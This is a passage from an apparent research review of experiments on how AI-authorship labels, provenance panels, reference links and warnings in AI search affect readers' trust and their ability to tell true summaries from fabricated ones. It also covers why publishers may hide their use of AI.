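Participants then rated each summary from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual):

| What readers saw | True summaries | Fabricated summaries | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 5.78 | 6.28 | −0.50 |
| "Made with AI" | 6.70 | 5.04 | +1.66 |
| Provenance Density | 8.08 | 3.93 | +4.15 |

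The panel's gap is 1.82 standard deviations, which is very large for this kind of experiment, while the banner's is 0.68. One participant thought the banner "seemed like a warning vs being informative".

Zhang, Huang and colleagues conclude that "Made with AI" labels make readers discount accurate text as well as fabrications. Their averages don't fit that conclusion well, because true summaries scored higher with the label than without it. It is also odd that the label would help people spot fabrications, since it was identical on true and false summaries.

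The choice of topics may explain both puzzles. Without a label, the true summaries were all about quantum computing and the fabricated ones were about silk and matcha. With the banner, the topics were swapped. If people rate any summary about quantum computing 1.08 points lower, perhaps because it is harder to follow, and any true summary 0.58 points higher, the gaps would be −0.50 without a label and +1.66 with the banner, even if the banner did nothing to help readers tell true from false. This is only one possible explanation, but the averages can't rule it out.

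The same topic effect can't explain the panel's gap of 4.15. If anything, it would have narrowed the gap, because some of the true summaries beside the panel were about quantum computing and none of the fabricated ones were. But all the fabricated summaries beside the panel were about matcha, so the exact size of the gap may not hold for other subjects.

A more serious limit is that the panel was always right. The researchers set it by hand to show full support for every true summary and none for any fabricated one, so participants who believed it effectively had the answers. The experiment shows that people will follow a clear and correct signal about evidence, but it did not test how they would respond to one that is sometimes wrong.

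Judging by the team's test of its own scoring software, a live panel would often be wrong and would probably reassure readers about many false answers. A true answer outscored a false one only 53.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Answers to the 150 test questions about common misconceptions scored 0.79 on average, above the researchers' 0.7 threshold for high trust, although 38 of those answers were false.

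As a rough calculation, suppose that readers simply follow the panel, giving 8.08 to anything it supports and 3.93 to anything it doesn't. If the panel judges 80% of summaries correctly, the gap between true and fabricated ones shrinks from 4.15 to 2.5. If it judges only half correctly, the gap disappears. To match the banner's gap of 1.66, the panel would have to be right about 70% of the time. An assistant would need to show that its checks are at least that accurate before displaying a count of verified claims.

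### Links and warnings in AI search

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports the largest experiment on AI search. A representative sample of 4,927 American adults read answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, inflation and how often adults need vaccines. The text came from Google's AI Overviews. Some participants saw it as an AI answer, and others saw the same information as ordinary search results. The researchers also added different features to the AI answer for different groups.

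People trusted the information slightly less when they believed that AI had produced it, though this result did not survive one of the researchers' statistical checks. The effects of the added features held up better:

- Links to references raised trust, and they did so equally whether the links were valid or were broken or invented.
- Colouring passages by the model's confidence lowered trust, even when some of the passages were marked as high-confidence.
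- A low share of users who had supposedly found the answer helpful lowered trust compared with a high share, although the researchers had picked the percentages at random.
- An explanation of how AI search works had no effect on average.

The result for links matters most here because a link to a content farm can make an answer more convincing simply by being there, and a reader who doesn't open it can't know what it leads to. That is a good reason for an assistant to put some information about a source where readers will see it without clicking. But the effect varied by subject. Links clearly raised trust for three of the nine questions, on inflation, police oversight and jobs lost to AI, but not for those on vaccines or healthcare.

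The coloured passages, the closest thing in the experiment to a warning such as "this page may be AI-generated", show how a warning can backfire. People who saw the colours had a reason to check the answer, but they clicked less and spent less time on it than people who saw the plain AI answer. Links increased both clicks and time. An assistant that warns about a page might therefore do well to offer a better source beside the warning, such as the market's own notice or a number to call.

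Li and Aral also found that people with more trust in the AI answers clicked more but spent less time reading. They suggest that trust makes people less critical. That may be right, but they didn't assign people a level of trust, so people in a hurry may have given high ratings and moved on.

### Whether readers notice a label or check further

A label can't help a reader who doesn't see it. In Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments, some participants admitted they had missed the label, a small banner under the only image on the screen. The researchers expect more people to miss it in a busy feed or a list of search results. Mitrevska and colleagues tracked the eyes of 30 people looking at labelled and unlabelled faces. Labels led to more and shorter glances but didn't increase total viewing time. If reading works the same way, ten labels in an answer might mostly take attention away from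 the answer.

People who notice a label may still not check the post. Wittenberg and colleagues asked people how likely they were to look for more information about the post. The label "AI-Generated" made no measurable difference in either experiment, and when a label said the image had been altered, people said they were less likely to look. Perhaps they felt the label had told them enough.

More detailed notices may affect readers more. LeeYouk describes research on news disclosures that covered how a newsroom had used AI, who had overseen it and who was accountable. Readers who saw the detailed versions checked sources more, but they also reported less trust and less interest in subscribing. For a reader deciding about a medicine, more checking would be worth some lost trust, though the publisher may disagree.

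No published experiment seems to have labelled individual citations inside an assistant's answer, so all of this evidence is indirect. Unlike a label on a headline, which describes the words in front of the reader, a label on a citation describes a page the reader will probably never open. Because a model also wrote the answer, some readers might think "AI-generated" referred to the answer, while others might already distrust the answer and ignore the label.

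A direct test wouldn't be difficult. Researchers could show people the same answer about Cai Be with an unlabelled link, a link marked "probably AI-generated", or a note that no second source confirms the opening hours. If the market were open in half the cases and closed in the rest, one experiment could measure trust, the difference in trust between true and false claims, and clicks. It would also show whether the authorship label adds anything to the note about confirmation.

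### What readers assume about unlabelled pages

If some links have an AI label, readers may conclude that people wrote the others, or even that somebody has checked them. Researchers have found a similar "implied truth effect" with fact-checking. When only some false stories carry a warning, people believe the unmarked ones more.

Evidence that AI labels do the same is mixed. Altay and Gilardi found no significant effect on unlabelled headlines in either experiment. The second was a fairly demanding test because participants had read that every AI-generated headline would be labelled, so they could infer that a person had written the rest. Ratings of unlabelled headlines rose by 0.04 points on the six-point scale and, given the margin of error, a rise much above 0.11 is unlikely.

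For images, LeeYouk describes a less reassuring result by Höltervennhoff and colleagues. Labelling AI-generated pictures made people less likely to believe false claims shown with them. But it also made people more receptive to false claims shown with human-made pictures, and more doubtful of true claims shown with labelled ones. People seem to have judged the claims by the label, which shows only how a picture was made. Wittenberg and colleagues raise the same risk but didn't test it, because each participant saw only one post.

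The harm depends on what readers assume about unlabelled pages. Suppose that 16% of pages are machine-written and an assistant labels only the few whose publishers admit to using AI. At the accuracy rates invented earlier, 90% for human-written pages and 75% for machine-written ones, unlabelled pages are right 87.6% of the time. A reader who believes people wrote all of them will expect 90%, which is a small mistake. A reader who thinks "unlabelled" means "verified" may expect 99%, a mistake that would be just as serious if people had written every page.

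An assistant could make the second mistake less common by marking what it has confirmed, so readers don't have to infer it from a missing label. But those marks would need to be accurate, for the same reason Provenance Density would.

### Why publishers may hide AI use

Most participants in Altay and Gilardi's first experiment favoured labelling AI-generated news, although the label lowered their ratings. A publisher that adds the labels readers want can therefore expect to lose trust.

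Suppose, again with invented figures, that a website loses 4% of its readers if it admits to using AI, and 20% if it hides this and gets caught. On average, it loses fewer readers by hiding it if the chance of getting caught is below one in five. A content farm that can start again under a new name loses almost nothing by getting caught, so it has even less reason to be honest.

LeeYouk interviewed a creator who felt this pressure. The creator made finance and economics posts for an Instagram magazine linked to a Korean broadcaster, and used AI to extend pictures to fit the layout. None of the posts disclosed this. The creator considered the edits minor and worried that people who saw an AI label would assume AI had made the whole post and scroll past. Altay and Gilardi's second experiment suggests that the worry was reasonable. But LeeYouk interviewed only two creators, so the example doesn't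 show how common this motive is.

Allaham and Diakopoulos checked 200 machine-written pages and found no disclosure on any of them. That finding also fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because some publishers may not have thought about disclosure, and few were legally required to disclose at the time.

An assistant that labels only the pages whose publishers admit to using AI gives publishers more reason to hide it. If the assistant also labels pages that a good detector flags, hiding AI use is less likely to work. It could also give honest publishers a milder label, such as "AI draft, checked by an editor". When Altay and Gilardi told people that a journalist had been involved, the label had no measurable effect on their ratings. But a content farm could also claim to have an editor, so the assistant should give the milder label only to publishers with a record of real checking.

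LeeYouk tested a prototype social media feed where creators could record how they had used AI and build a public history of disclosure. The 15 viewers used these histories to judge creators, but thinking well of a disclosure didn't consistently lead them to trust what the post showed. That seems right, because a site can fully disclose its use of AI and still give the wrong opening hours.
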